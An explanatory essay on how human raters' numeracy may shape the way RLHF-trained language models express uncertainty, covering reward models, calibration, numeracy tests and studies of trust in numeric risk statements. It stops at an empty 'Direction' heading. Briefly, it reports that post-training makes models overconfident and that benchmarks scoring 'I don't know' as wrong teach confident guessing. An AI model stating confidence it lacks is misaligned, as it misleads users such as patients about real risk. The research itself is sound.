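# How the numeracy of human raters shapes what language models learn about expressing uncertainty

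## How human ratings shape the way a model expresses uncertainty

Most public large language models have been trained partly by having people, called raters (or annotators or labelers), compare the models' answers and pick the better one. Raters' choices influence whether a model that is uncertain answers flatly, adds "I think", or gives a percentage. Raters differ in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities and proportions. Someone who finds percentages hard to read may judge an answer that contains one differently from someone who reads them easily. If so, raters' numeracy could affect how often, and how well, models put numbers on their uncertainty. No published study appears to have measured raters' numeracy together with their choices, so the case for this effect rests on findings about its separate parts.

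### One question, six answers

Suppose a clinic has called a woman back for more tests after a screening mammogram, and she asks a model whether she has breast cancer. In the United States about 10% of mammograms lead to a callback, and about 7% of those callbacks end in a diagnosis of cancer, according to Winstead, in *Some Women Avoid Breast Cancer Screening After False-Positive Mammogram Results*, an article from the US National Cancer Institute. The American Cancer Society's *Getting Called Back After a Mammogram* puts the share of called-back women who have cancer at fewer than 1 in 10. A model could answer her in any of these ways (the limits of the range are illustrative):

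| Form | Example answer | What the form gives |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | "You do not have cancer." | A claim with no sign of doubt |
| Hedge | "I think it isn't cancer, but I'm not certain." | A phrase that marks the speaker as unsure |
| Verbal probability | "Cancer is unlikely." | A likelihood in words |
| Numeric probability | "There is about a 7% chance that it is cancer." | A likelihood as a number |
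| Range | "The chance is between 5% and 10%." | An interval that, on the speaker's account, contains the true value |
| Answer from a base rate | "Of every 100 women called back, about 7 have cancer. Your images could raise or lower that figure for you." | How common the condition is in the relevant group, before the particulars of the case |

A hedge shows that the speaker has doubts but not how large they are. A verbal probability gives a rough size, but readers disagree about what it is. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes the official scales that several bodies use to tie words to numbers. A 7% chance is "very unlikely" on the European Food Safety Authority's scale, "highly unlikely" on NATO's, and both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" on the scale used by the IPCC, the climate panel. Ordinary readers vary more, and have translated "not certain" into anything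 from 5% to 70%. They also disagree about common words such as "likely", as shown by the older surveys collected in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). In one survey "likely" meant 72% on average, and in another the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%.

Numbers remove that ambiguity, though a single number can still hide how uncertain the estimate is. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* ranks nine ways of expressing uncertainty by precision, from a full probability distribution down to an explicit denial that any uncertainty exists. Its example of "no mention of uncertainty", near the bottom, is a heart-risk calculator that gives a patient's risk as "12.3%". The figure shows how likely the patient is to fall ill, but not how uncertain that estimate is. A range around the figure would show this. Ranges can also describe amounts, such as "1–4 mm of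 rain", which Teigen contrasts with a "70% chance of rain".

An answer that uses a base rate has to name the group, because the rate can differ greatly between groups. Out of 1,000 mammograms, about 100 lead to a callback and about 7 to a cancer diagnosis, so the cancer rate is 0.7% among all mammograms and 7% among callbacks. The estimate also depends on what the mammogram shows. Radiologists sort abnormal findings into categories from "probably benign" to "highly suggestive of cancer", and a woman in the latter category has a chance of cancer well above 7%.

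### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency: claims that a speaker makes at 70% should be true 70% of the time. It belongs to a body of answers and not to any one of them. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measure it with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into ten bands by confidence, take the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight:

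ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

A model that tells 1,000 called-back women "You do not have cancer" will be right about 930 times. If a flat assertion counts as 100% confidence, its calibration error is 7 percentage points. A model that gives every woman a 7% chance of cancer has a calibration error of zero, though it does nothing to tell one woman's case from another's. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, also rewards telling cases apart. Lower is better, and the constant 7% scores only slightly better than the flat denial, at 0.065 against 0.070. A rater who sees one woman's question, usually without learning her test results, cannot observe this difference in scores.

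### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score well on a measure learned from people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats OpenAI's three-step recipe for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, as canonical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that recipe in detail.

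The developers began with a model that had learned to continue text from the internet. They then trained it on example answers to about 13,000 prompts so that it would answer questions instead of continuing them.

They then collected preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers each and a record of which answer a rater preferred. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Lambert points out that an answer only has to look better than the alternative to win, so it need not be correct.

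From these pairs the developers trained a reward model, which gives any answer a single score that predicts raters' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), a penalty that is large whenever the rejected answer has the higher score.

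Suppose that over many pairs like the mammogram example, raters pick the bare assertion 60% of the time and the answer with "7%" the other 40%. The reward gap that best fits those choices is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the bare assertion. The formula has no term for whether an answer was true, so the reward model learns about truth only as far as raters recognised it and cared. It also has no term for who made the choice. A statistician's vote counts the same as that of someone who finds percentages opaque, so what the reward model learns depends on the mix of raters in the pool.

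In the last step nobody rates anything. The model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward, the developers subtract a penalty. In its basic form the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

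averaged over prompts x and the model's answers y. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the exact maximum, the odds of writing A instead of B equal the old odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Take the gap of 0.41 and a model that was equally likely to write either answer. With β = 1 it ends up writing the bare assertion 60% of the time, which reproduces the raters' split. With β = 0.1 the odds become about 58 to 1. Real training only approximates this maximum, but the calculation explains how a modest majority among raters can turn into a near-uniform habit in a model.

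### Four premises

Raters' numeracy can affect how models express uncertainty only if four things are true.

1. Numeracy changes how people judge quantified answers. An experiment would refute this if people with high and low scores on numeracy tests, given the same pairs, picked the answer with a number equally often.
2. Rater pools contain enough people of lower numeracy to matter. Test scores from working raters would refute this if nearly all of them handled probabilities well.
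3. The choices of these raters leave a mark in preference data and reward models. Developers could refute this by removing those choices, retraining the reward model and finding the same gap in reward between quantified and unquantified answers.
4. Training turns that mark into behaviour. The test would be to train two copies of a model, one against each of those reward models. If both copies used hedges, numbers and ranges equally often, and with equal calibration, the premise would fall.

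Training depends on which answer raters choose, so differences in how well they understand numbers do not by themselves show how they will judge quantified answers. A rater may misread "7%" and still choose the answer that contains it because, as Teigen notes, numbers suggest that the speaker is an expert.

The make-up of rater pools is hard to see from outside. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors for how well they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with its researchers, neither of which is a good measure of how they interpret probabilities. To save money, it had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so a label often depended on one person's reading of a percentage. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. That would help when raters know they don't understand a statistic, but not when they confidently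 misread it. Human raters may also have less influence than they did in 2022. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgment by another AI model costs less than a cent. The mix of human and AI judgments used for the latest models is unknown.

Raters can influence how a model expresses uncertainty only if developers show them answers that differ in how they express it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separate the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. If both answers in every pair are bare assertions, even highly numerate raters cannot record a preference for ranges. Where the answers do differ, the evidence on how much the identity of the raters matters is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four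 groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of their own raters 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop is evidence against a large effect of who does the rating. But the experiment did not compare raters by numeracy, and it averaged over all kinds of prompts, nearly half of them requests to generate text, where probabilities seldom come up. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a much larger effect on a narrower kind of judgment. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency is not the same as low numeracy, but the result makes it plausible that a subset of raters can change the labels on particular questions.

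Training after the initial stage clearly changes how confident models are. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six openly available models with their own earlier versions on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but calibration error rose by 13.1. When the researchers asked for confidence as a percentage, all six were again worse calibrated than before. The comparison covers everything developers did after the initial training, including training on example answers, so it cannot isolate the raters' effect. It is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 finding, reported in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), that RLHF improved the calibration of confidence stated in numbers while harming that of the model's internal probabilities. Benchmarks could explain the worse calibration without any influence from raters. *Calibration as a First-Class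 Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Developers who tune models to such benchmarks would teach them to guess confidently, however numerate the raters were.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. Less numerate raters might favour unqualified answers because percentages take effort to read, or favour percentages because they look authoritative. Instructions can override either tendency. OpenAI told its contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this led the contractors to favour hedged answers, and the reward model to do the same. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The subject of the conversation also matters. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from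 the AI company Anthropic, Movva and colleagues found that answers which expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often, with length held constant. In PRISM, where raters were encouraged to raise contentious topics such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definitive opinions won 8 points less often.

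## What numeracy is and how it is measured

To find out whether raters' numeracy affects their choices, researchers need a way to measure it. Psychologists distinguish two kinds. Objective numeracy is the ability to work with numbers, measured by counting right answers on a test. Subjective numeracy is people's own view of that ability, together with how much they like using numbers. On a widely used questionnaire, people rate themselves from 1 to 6 on eight items. Four concern skill ("How good are you at working with fractions?") and four concern preference, such as how often they find numerical information useful. Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2023), in *The numeric understanding measures*, conclude from earlier work that subjective numeracy has more to do with the motivation to use numbers than with the ability.

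Self-ratings and test scores usually rise together, but many people overrate themselves. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* (Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero, 2014) cites a 2003 study in which 70% of participants called themselves good with numbers, but only 2% of that group answered three test questions correctly. Asking raters whether they are comfortable with statistics is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. The question could still be worth asking, since a rater who likes numbers may prefer an answer that contains one, whether or not they understand it.

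Statistical numeracy is the part of objective numeracy that deals with chance. *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) defines it as an understanding of calculations with probabilities and statistics, such as comparing proportions or converting between forms of probability. A rater needs this skill to judge an answer like "about a 7% chance".

### From three questions to adaptive tests

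The modern tests go back to a 1997 study by Schwartz and colleagues, who mailed information about mammograms to female military veterans. The 287 women who replied had an average age of 68, and 96% had finished high school. Only 20% answered all three numeracy questions correctly, and most could not convert 1 in 1,000 to 0.1%. Those with higher scores tended to interpret the figures on the benefits of screening more accurately.

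In 2001 Lipkus and colleagues extended the test to 11 questions. One asked how many people out of 1,000 would get a disease if the chance of getting it was 10% (the answer is 100). Even among well-educated adults in North Carolina, about 20% failed questions on the size of a risk. It made little difference whether a question was about medicine, money or gambling, which suggests that the test measures a general skill.

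These tests are too easy for many educated people. In one group of British doctors in training, the average score on the Lipkus test was 95%, and 64% got everything right. Cokely and colleagues designed the Berlin Numeracy Test to distinguish between people who score this high. They gave 28 candidate questions to 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former university students, and kept four. In the adaptive version, everyone starts with the same question, which about half of educated people get right. The next question is harder if they got the last one right and easier if they got it wrong. After two or three questions, which usually take less than three minutes in total, the test places them in one of four levels, each meant to hold a quarter of educated people.

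One of the easier Berlin questions is about a five-sided die. In 50 throws, how many will show an odd number on average? Three of the five sides (1, 3 and 5) are odd, so the answer is 3/5 of 50, or 30.

A harder question is set in a forest where 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. How likely is it that a poisonous mushroom is red? It helps to imagine 100 mushrooms:

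1. Twenty are red and 80 are not.
2. Of the 20 red ones, 20% are poisonous, which makes 4.
3. Of the 80 others, 5% are poisonous, which also makes 4.
4. Four of the 8 poisonous mushrooms are red, so the answer is 50%.

Someone who answers 20% has confused the chance that a red mushroom is poisonous with the chance that a poisonous mushroom is red. The woman called back after a mammogram can make the same mistake by confusing the chance she needs, that a woman who is called back has cancer, with the chance that a woman with cancer is called back.

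The Berlin test has the opposite weakness to its predecessors. According to Silverstein and colleagues, it barely distinguishes between people in roughly the lower 58% of the population. Their own Numeric Understanding Measures cover a wider span. They wrote 84 questions, tried them out on 490 online workers and estimated two properties of each question using this formula:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

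Here θ is the person's ability, measured in standard deviations from the average. The question's difficulty, β, is the ability at which half of people answer correctly, and α is how sharply the question separates people above that point from people below it. The formula uses the same logistic function that reward models use to turn a gap in reward into a probability. The adaptive version opens with a question for which β is 0 and α is 2.17. A person of average ability has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, compared with 90% for someone one standard deviation above average and 10% for someone one standard deviation below.

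The adaptive version gives each person four of the 13 questions and places them in one of nine levels. When 600 online workers took the new tests along with two older ones, including the Berlin test, the scores fitted a single underlying ability. Silverstein and colleagues keep the answers off the internet because people who have seen the questions before can answer from memory instead of skill. They also dropped 14 people who admitted looking up answers or using a calculator, and anyone testing paid raters online would face the same problem.

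### What the Berlin test predicts

Cokely and colleagues report 21 studies of the Berlin test with 5,336 participants in 15 countries. The main check on the test's validity came from the 300 people in Berlin, who also answered five questions about everyday risks, including claims about toothpaste, cancer screening and weather forecasts. Silverstein and colleagues later asked a similar question about what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Only 51% of their participants chose the correct answer, that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.

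In the Berlin group, the lowest-scoring quarter on the four-question paper version got 66% of the risk questions right, and the highest-scoring quarter got 84%. For each numeracy test, the table shows how many standard deviations the risk score rises per standard deviation on that test. The last two columns hold constant either fluid intelligence, measured with pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, or cognitive reflection, the tendency to check the first answer that comes to mind.

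| Numeracy test | Alone | With intelligence held constant | With cognitive reflection held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 3 questions | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Lipkus, 11 questions | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Berlin, adaptive | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Berlin, paper | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The Berlin test is the best predictor in every column, but it leaves most of the variation in how well people understood the risks unexplained. A coefficient of 0.34 means that scores on the paper version account for about 12% of that variation. The test is also short, so individual scores are noisy. Its internal consistency was 0.59, below the 0.7 that test designers usually want. A group that took it twice, five days apart, got very similar results (a correlation of 0.91), but the group had only 13 members. The test is therefore better suited to comparing groups of raters than to judging one rater.

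### Education and expertise

Ghazal and colleagues gave the Berlin test to 5,408 people in the Netherlands, 3,990 of whom came through an article in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* and 1,418 through a national numeracy survey. Among the newspaper readers, 72% had at least one degree, but education correlated only 0.21 with test scores, accounting for about 4% of the variation in scores. In the survey group, 30% held an advanced degree, but 43% scored in the lower half of the scale for educated people.

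The participants also judged a drug trial. Of 800 people who did not take the drug, 80 died after a heart attack, and of 100 people who took it, 16 died. The death rate was 10% without the drug and 16% with it, but the drug looks helpful if only the numbers of deaths are compared. About a quarter of the newspaper readers got this wrong. With age and gender held constant, numeracy test scores predicted accuracy much better than education did (coefficients of 0.19 and 0.045). Less numerate readers were also worse at knowing when they were wrong. At the lowest of the four numeracy levels, 27% were overconfident in their judgment of the drug, compared with 8% at the highest. This is a problem for instructions that tell raters to skip tasks they do not understand.

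These samples probably understate the link between education and numeracy. The participants chose to take a numeracy test, and the newspaper readers among them were unusually good at it. When nearly everyone in a sample is well educated and numerate, the correlation between the two shrinks.

Expertise in a field that uses numbers does not guarantee numeracy either. Among the newspaper readers, people in statistics and mathematics averaged 92% of the maximum score, and those in medicine and health averaged 83%. Those in banking and finance averaged 79%, slightly below those in the humanities and arts. Cokely and colleagues tested 51 American physician assistants about to finish their training, and 16% scored at the lowest of the four levels. A rater hired for medical knowledge may know what a mammogram can detect but still misjudge a statement about the chance of cancer.

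### Reflection, intelligence and anxiety

Numeracy tests overlap with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x is 5 cents. Many psychologists have treated the question as a test of whether people check their intuitions.

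Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, argue that the Cognitive Reflection Test is largely a test of arithmetic. They split each response into two steps: reflection, which meant avoiding the intuitive answer, and calculation, which meant then reaching the right one. One question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. In a sample of about 1,400 American adults, 78% gave the intuitive answer of 10 cents, 14% gave the correct answer of 5 cents, and 8% gave some other answer. More than a third of the people who avoided the intuitive answer therefore still got the sum wrong.

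The researchers then checked which step predicted consistent judgments of risk. Someone who gives an 80% chance of driving without an accident for five years and a 40% chance of having one in the same period is inconsistent, because the two figures should add up to 100%. Calculation predicted fewer such errors, and reflection did not improve the prediction once calculation was included. A second study, with 1,478 members of a survey panel, found a similar result for a wider set of decision errors. Numeracy predicted fewer of them even after the researchers accounted for income, education, intelligence and both parts of the reflection test. If the result also holds for rating, telling raters to slow down and double-check would do little to help those who cannot do the calculation.

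Numeracy tests may partly measure general ability. Berlin scores correlate about 0.5 with Raven's matrices, roughly as strongly as they correlate with the older numeracy tests. Researchers usually respond by controlling for intelligence, as Sinayev and Peters did, but the intelligence measure in that study had a reliability of only 0.48. An imprecise measure removes only part of the influence of intelligence, and the rest can be wrongly attributed to numeracy. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this problem in their comparisons. The separate effect of numeracy is probably smaller than the published coefficients suggest, and those are already modest. In Sinayev and Peters's second study, numeracy explained an extra 2% of the variation in decision errors, and the full model explained 7%.

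Experiments that try to improve numeracy give better evidence that it is a separate skill. Silverstein and colleagues cite one in which raising college students' numeracy protected their financial literacy over a semester, and another in which raising online participants' numeracy made their judgments of risk more consistent. Because of the overlap, research on raters needs more than a numeracy test. If low scorers disliked answers with percentages, the cause could be difficulty with numbers or with complicated answers in general. Giving the same raters a vocabulary or reasoning test would help to distinguish the two.

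Anxiety is another possible reason for a low score. Mathematics anxiety is the tension some people feel when dealing with numbers, and it can affect people who can do the work. Cokely and colleagues measured anxiety about tests in general and found only a weak link with Berlin scores (correlations between −0.09 and −0.16, depending on the version). They suggest that anxious people may practise less and so develop less skill. A rater who avoids numbers out of anxiety might reject a quantified answer even if they understood it.

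### Numeracy in the adult population

The best figures for whole populations come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The survey covers everyday mathematics more broadly than the Berlin test, so its levels cannot be converted to Berlin scores. The shares below are averages from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

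| Level | Share of adults | What adults at this level can typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.6% | Solve one-step problems with small whole numbers |
| 1 | 16.3% | Use decimals and common fractions and percentages in simple tasks |
| 2 | 30.6% | Carry out calculations with several steps and evaluate simple claims |
| 3 | 30.6% | Combine several sources of data in less familiar settings |
| 4 | 12.2% | Plan solutions to complex problems in unfamiliar settings |
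| 5 | 1.7% | Judge whether a set of data supports a claim |

A quarter of adults are at Level 1 or below. According to the OECD's *Adult numeracy skills*, people at Level 1 are likely to struggle with tasks that have several steps. They could probably read "7 of every 100 women", but might find it hard to follow an answer that adjusts the figure based on one woman's images. Only 14% of adults reach Level 4 or 5, where people can critically evaluate statistical claims.

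Adult numeracy differs widely between countries. The share of adults at Level 1 or below is 10% in Japan and 56% in Chile, and FE Week, an English education newspaper, reports 21% for England. Finland has the largest share of adults at the top two levels (31%) and Chile the smallest (2%). The United States averages 249 points on the 500-point scale, below the OECD average of 263, but it has one of the widest gaps between its strongest and weakest adults. A pool of American raters could therefore be much more or much less numerate than the national average, depending on how a company recruits them.

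Across whole populations, education matters far more than the Dutch correlation suggests. In the United States, France, Germany, Singapore and Switzerland, graduates outscore adults who did not complete upper secondary school by more than 102 points in numeracy, or about two levels. In Spain, Italy and several other countries, the gap is less than 61 points. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics average 304 points, and other graduates average 285. Both averages fall within Level 3, below the levels at which the OECD expects people to evaluate statistical claims critically.

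## How numeracy affects trust in numeric and verbal probabilities

A patient who hears "about a 7% chance" may like getting a number or wish the doctor had left it out, and she may trust the doctor more or less because of it. She may not understand the number, or she may understand it but not let it change what she believes. Numeracy may affect one of these reactions without affecting another. A rater's choice between two answers records something close to liking or trust, while the best evidence on numeracy concerns whether people use the number to revise their beliefs.

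### Trust in the speaker

*The effect of numerical statements of risk on trust and comfort* (Gurmankin, Baron and Armstrong, 2004) reports the experiment that bears most directly on the first premise. In it, 115 people read four stories about patients whose symptoms might point to cancer, each in three versions. The doctor described the risk in words in one version, and as a percentage or a fraction in the other two. Participants trusted the numeric versions more (t = 4.0, where anything above about 2 is unlikely to be chance) and felt more comfortable with them (t = 3.4). They were also less likely to suspect the doctor of playing the risk down, and no more likely to suspect exaggeration.

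This average obscures a difference by numeracy. Dieckmann (2007), in *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the experiment, reports that participants with the lowest numeracy scores trusted the words more, while those with the highest scores trusted the numbers more. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and education. The premise predicts this pattern, but Dieckmann does not report how large the difference was, and with 115 participants, the lowest- and highest-scoring groups must have been small.

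Dieckmann's own experiment did not reproduce it. He gave 305 adults a mock intelligence forecast that put the chance of a terrorist attack at 5% or 20%. Depending on the group, the forecast gave the chance in words ("highly unlikely" or "fairly unlikely"), as a frequency such as 5 in 100, as a percentage, or as a percentage with a range. Participants rated how useful the forecast was, how knowledgeable its source seemed and how much they trusted it. They rated numeric forecasts slightly higher than verbal ones on the three ratings combined, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Less numerate participants gave higher ratings overall.

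Less numerate participants rated frequencies above percentages, while more numerate participants did the opposite, and trust contributed most to this difference. The effect was small (r = 0.17, or about 3% of the variation) and appeared only when the stated chance was 5%. Less numerate participants also rated frequencies above words, which suggests they didn't distrust numbers in general. Researchers who test raters only with percentages could therefore mistake a dislike of percentages for a dislike of all numbers. Less numerate raters might respond better to "Of every 100 women called back, about 7 have cancer" than to "a 7% chance".

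Gurmankin and colleagues' participants saw all the versions and could compare them, much as raters do, while Dieckmann's participants each saw only one. Dieckmann also spread his participants over 16 conditions, with about 20 people in each, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

### What people want to receive

Most people who have to choose between numbers and words say they want numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of lay people, 11 of which asked about preferences, in 12 samples. In 10 of those samples, a majority wanted numbers, alone or with words. In the other two, 53% of parents answering questions about newborn care and 52% of women at follow-up visits for breast cancer preferred words.

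Across the 12 samples, 670 of 2,092 people (32%) chose words alone. Several of the surveys let people ask for both formats or express no preference, which makes them a poor model of a choice between two answers. In five samples nearly everyone chose one format, and 613 patients chose numbers while 350 chose words, even though they weren't selected for their numeracy. If raters split the same way, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the numeric answer a reward lead of ln(613 ÷ 350), or about 0.56.

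The surveys cannot show whether the third who wanted words were less numerate, because few of the studies described their participants in enough detail. Andreadis and colleagues draw no conclusion about numeracy. They mention other research in which more numerate people preferred numbers more strongly, but that research is the experiment by Gurmankin and colleagues, so citing it adds no independent support.

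Preferences also varied widely, with between 5% and 53% of a sample choosing words alone. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) graded the evidence from 161 articles on formats for single probabilities in health. They rated the evidence on preferences as weak, which under their rules means either that some credible findings show an effect and others show none, or that only one highly credible finding exists. For comparisons of numbers with words, they counted 20 findings on preference and none on trust. The two reviews share several authors and do not contradict each other. A majority often prefers numbers, but its size is hard to predict from one group to the next.

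### How people read the words

Patients have good reason to ask for numbers. The table gives Andreadis and colleagues' pooled averages for five common probability terms, with the lowest and highest numeric interpretations that individuals gave.

| Term | Average reading | Individual readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0% to 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0% to 85% |
| Common | 59% | 10% to 100% |
| Probable | 70% | 20% to 100% |
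| Very likely | 84% | 20% to 100% |

Some readers thus assign "rare" a higher probability than others assign "common". Official definitions do not help much. European guidelines for drug leaflets reserve "rare" for side effects with probabilities between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the average lay reading is at least 100 times too high. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) found the same tendency in ten randomised trials, where common verbal labels led people to overestimate the risk of side effects.

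Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether an official scale helps readers interpret probability words as intended. They showed 1,202 people NATO's scale of probability words and then a forecast that used a word, a numeric range or both. Readers' estimates matched the intended meaning better with numbers than with words alone, and adding the word to the number did not improve the match further. Mandel and Irwin also cite earlier research in which more numerate readers interpreted probability words more closely in line with such a scale. Less numerate people may therefore have more trouble with probability words as well as with numbers. Part of this difference could come from the test itself, because people have to give a number to show how they interpret a word.

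People may not understand numeric probabilities either. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, cites a survey of the general US population in which a quarter of respondents could not say whether 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk, and 30% could not convert 20 in 100 to a percentage.

People can value a bet less when its odds are given in words, even if they understand the words roughly as intended. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) had 200 people in the UK draw lottery tickets that paid 200 pence or nothing. Some were told their chance of winning in words and others as a percentage, and each then named the lowest price at which they would sell. The researchers compared the numeric group with those in the verbal group who had read the words roughly as intended, matching for age and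 gender. People told "about as likely as not" asked 14 pence less than those told "50%", and people told "likely" asked 23 pence less than those told "75%". There was no reliable difference at 1%, 25% or 99%. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the gap to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid bets whose odds are unclear.

Participants also took the Berlin Numeracy Test. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning was worth 2 pence on average, but participants typically asked for about 75 pence. The highest-scoring quarter asked for 39 pence less than the lowest-scoring quarter, so their prices were closer to the ticket's value. However, the analysis treats numeracy as a separate influence and does not test whether less numerate people minded the vague words less.

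### Whether people use the number

Numeracy most clearly affects how people use a number they are given. In another of Dieckmann's experiments, 87 people, most of them graduate or law students, each read four forecasts of terrorist attacks. All four forecasts included a narrative describing the evidence, and three also stated a probability, of 1%, 5% or 10%. Participants then estimated how likely each attack was. Many stayed close to the stated figure, but others went far above it, and the average estimate for the "1%" forecast was 22%. Only 68% thought the attack with a stated chance of 10% was more likely than the one with a stated chance of 1%.

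Dieckmann then measured how steeply the estimates (on a logarithmic scale) rose with the stated probability and with participants' ratings of how credible and coherent the narrative was.

| Numeracy of the reader | Slope for stated probability | Slope for narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 50th percentile | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 75th percentile | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The two columns use different units, so only values within the same column can be compared. The less numerate readers hardly responded to the stated probability and responded more to the narrative than the more numerate readers did. They were still not innumerate by ordinary standards, since their median score was 13 out of 15.

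Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) reached the same conclusion in two studies, reported in *The Use of narrative evidence and explicit likelihood by decisionmakers*. The article appears to draw on the same research as the thesis, so it should not count as a replication. It adds that readers at every level of numeracy could use the stated probability when a forecast had no narrative. Less numerate readers can take in a number but give it less weight when a story accompanies it. This matters for raters because a model seldom gives a probability without several sentences of explanation. In *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*, Peters lists other things that less numerate people rely on more, including their mood and their trust or distrust of experts.

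One reason may be that they look at numbers less. Tiede, Bjälkebring and Peters, in *Numeracy, numeric attention, and number use*, had 399 online workers choose repeatedly between two products. Each product had ratings from three reviewers, hidden behind boxes that opened when a participant moved the mouse over them. Some participants saw only numeric ratings from 0 to 100, while others also saw verbal labels such as "good". In half of the trials, the average number favoured one product and the labels favoured the other, so the choice showed whether a participant had relied on the numbers or the labels.

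People who scored higher on the numeracy test more often chose the product with the better numbers (b = 0.28, p = 0.001). They also opened the numeric boxes more often and for longer, and how often they opened them statistically accounted for the link between numeracy and choice. Neither intelligence nor self-rated numeracy had an effect, which weakens the case for asking raters whether they like numbers. However, the numbers were ratings rather than probabilities, and participants were choosing between products, not between a text with numbers and a text without them.

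Dieckmann also describes experiments by Peters and colleagues in which participants judged how dangerous a patient, Mr Jones, was. One group read that 10 of every 100 patients similar to him would commit an act of violence after leaving hospital, and another group read that 10% would. Less numerate participants thought Mr Jones less dangerous when they saw the percentage, perhaps because reading about 10 patients made them picture a violent act more vividly. The format made no difference to more numerate participants.

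In another of these experiments, greater numeracy led to worse judgments. Participants rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9. For some, the other 29 outcomes paid nothing, and for others they cost 5 cents. More numerate people rated the version with the loss as more attractive, although it was worse, apparently because $9 looks impressive next to 5 cents. Less numerate people rated the two versions equally. Highly numerate raters may likewise be impressed by a figure that adds nothing to an answer.

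Numbers are often harder to process than stories, and that difficulty, rather than the numeric format itself, could be what puts people off. Zou's *The Roles of Processing Difficulty and Numeracy* cites a study in which people's use of information depended on its difficulty, not its type. If that holds for raters, even the less numerate could prefer a simple number to a complicated explanation.

### Direction

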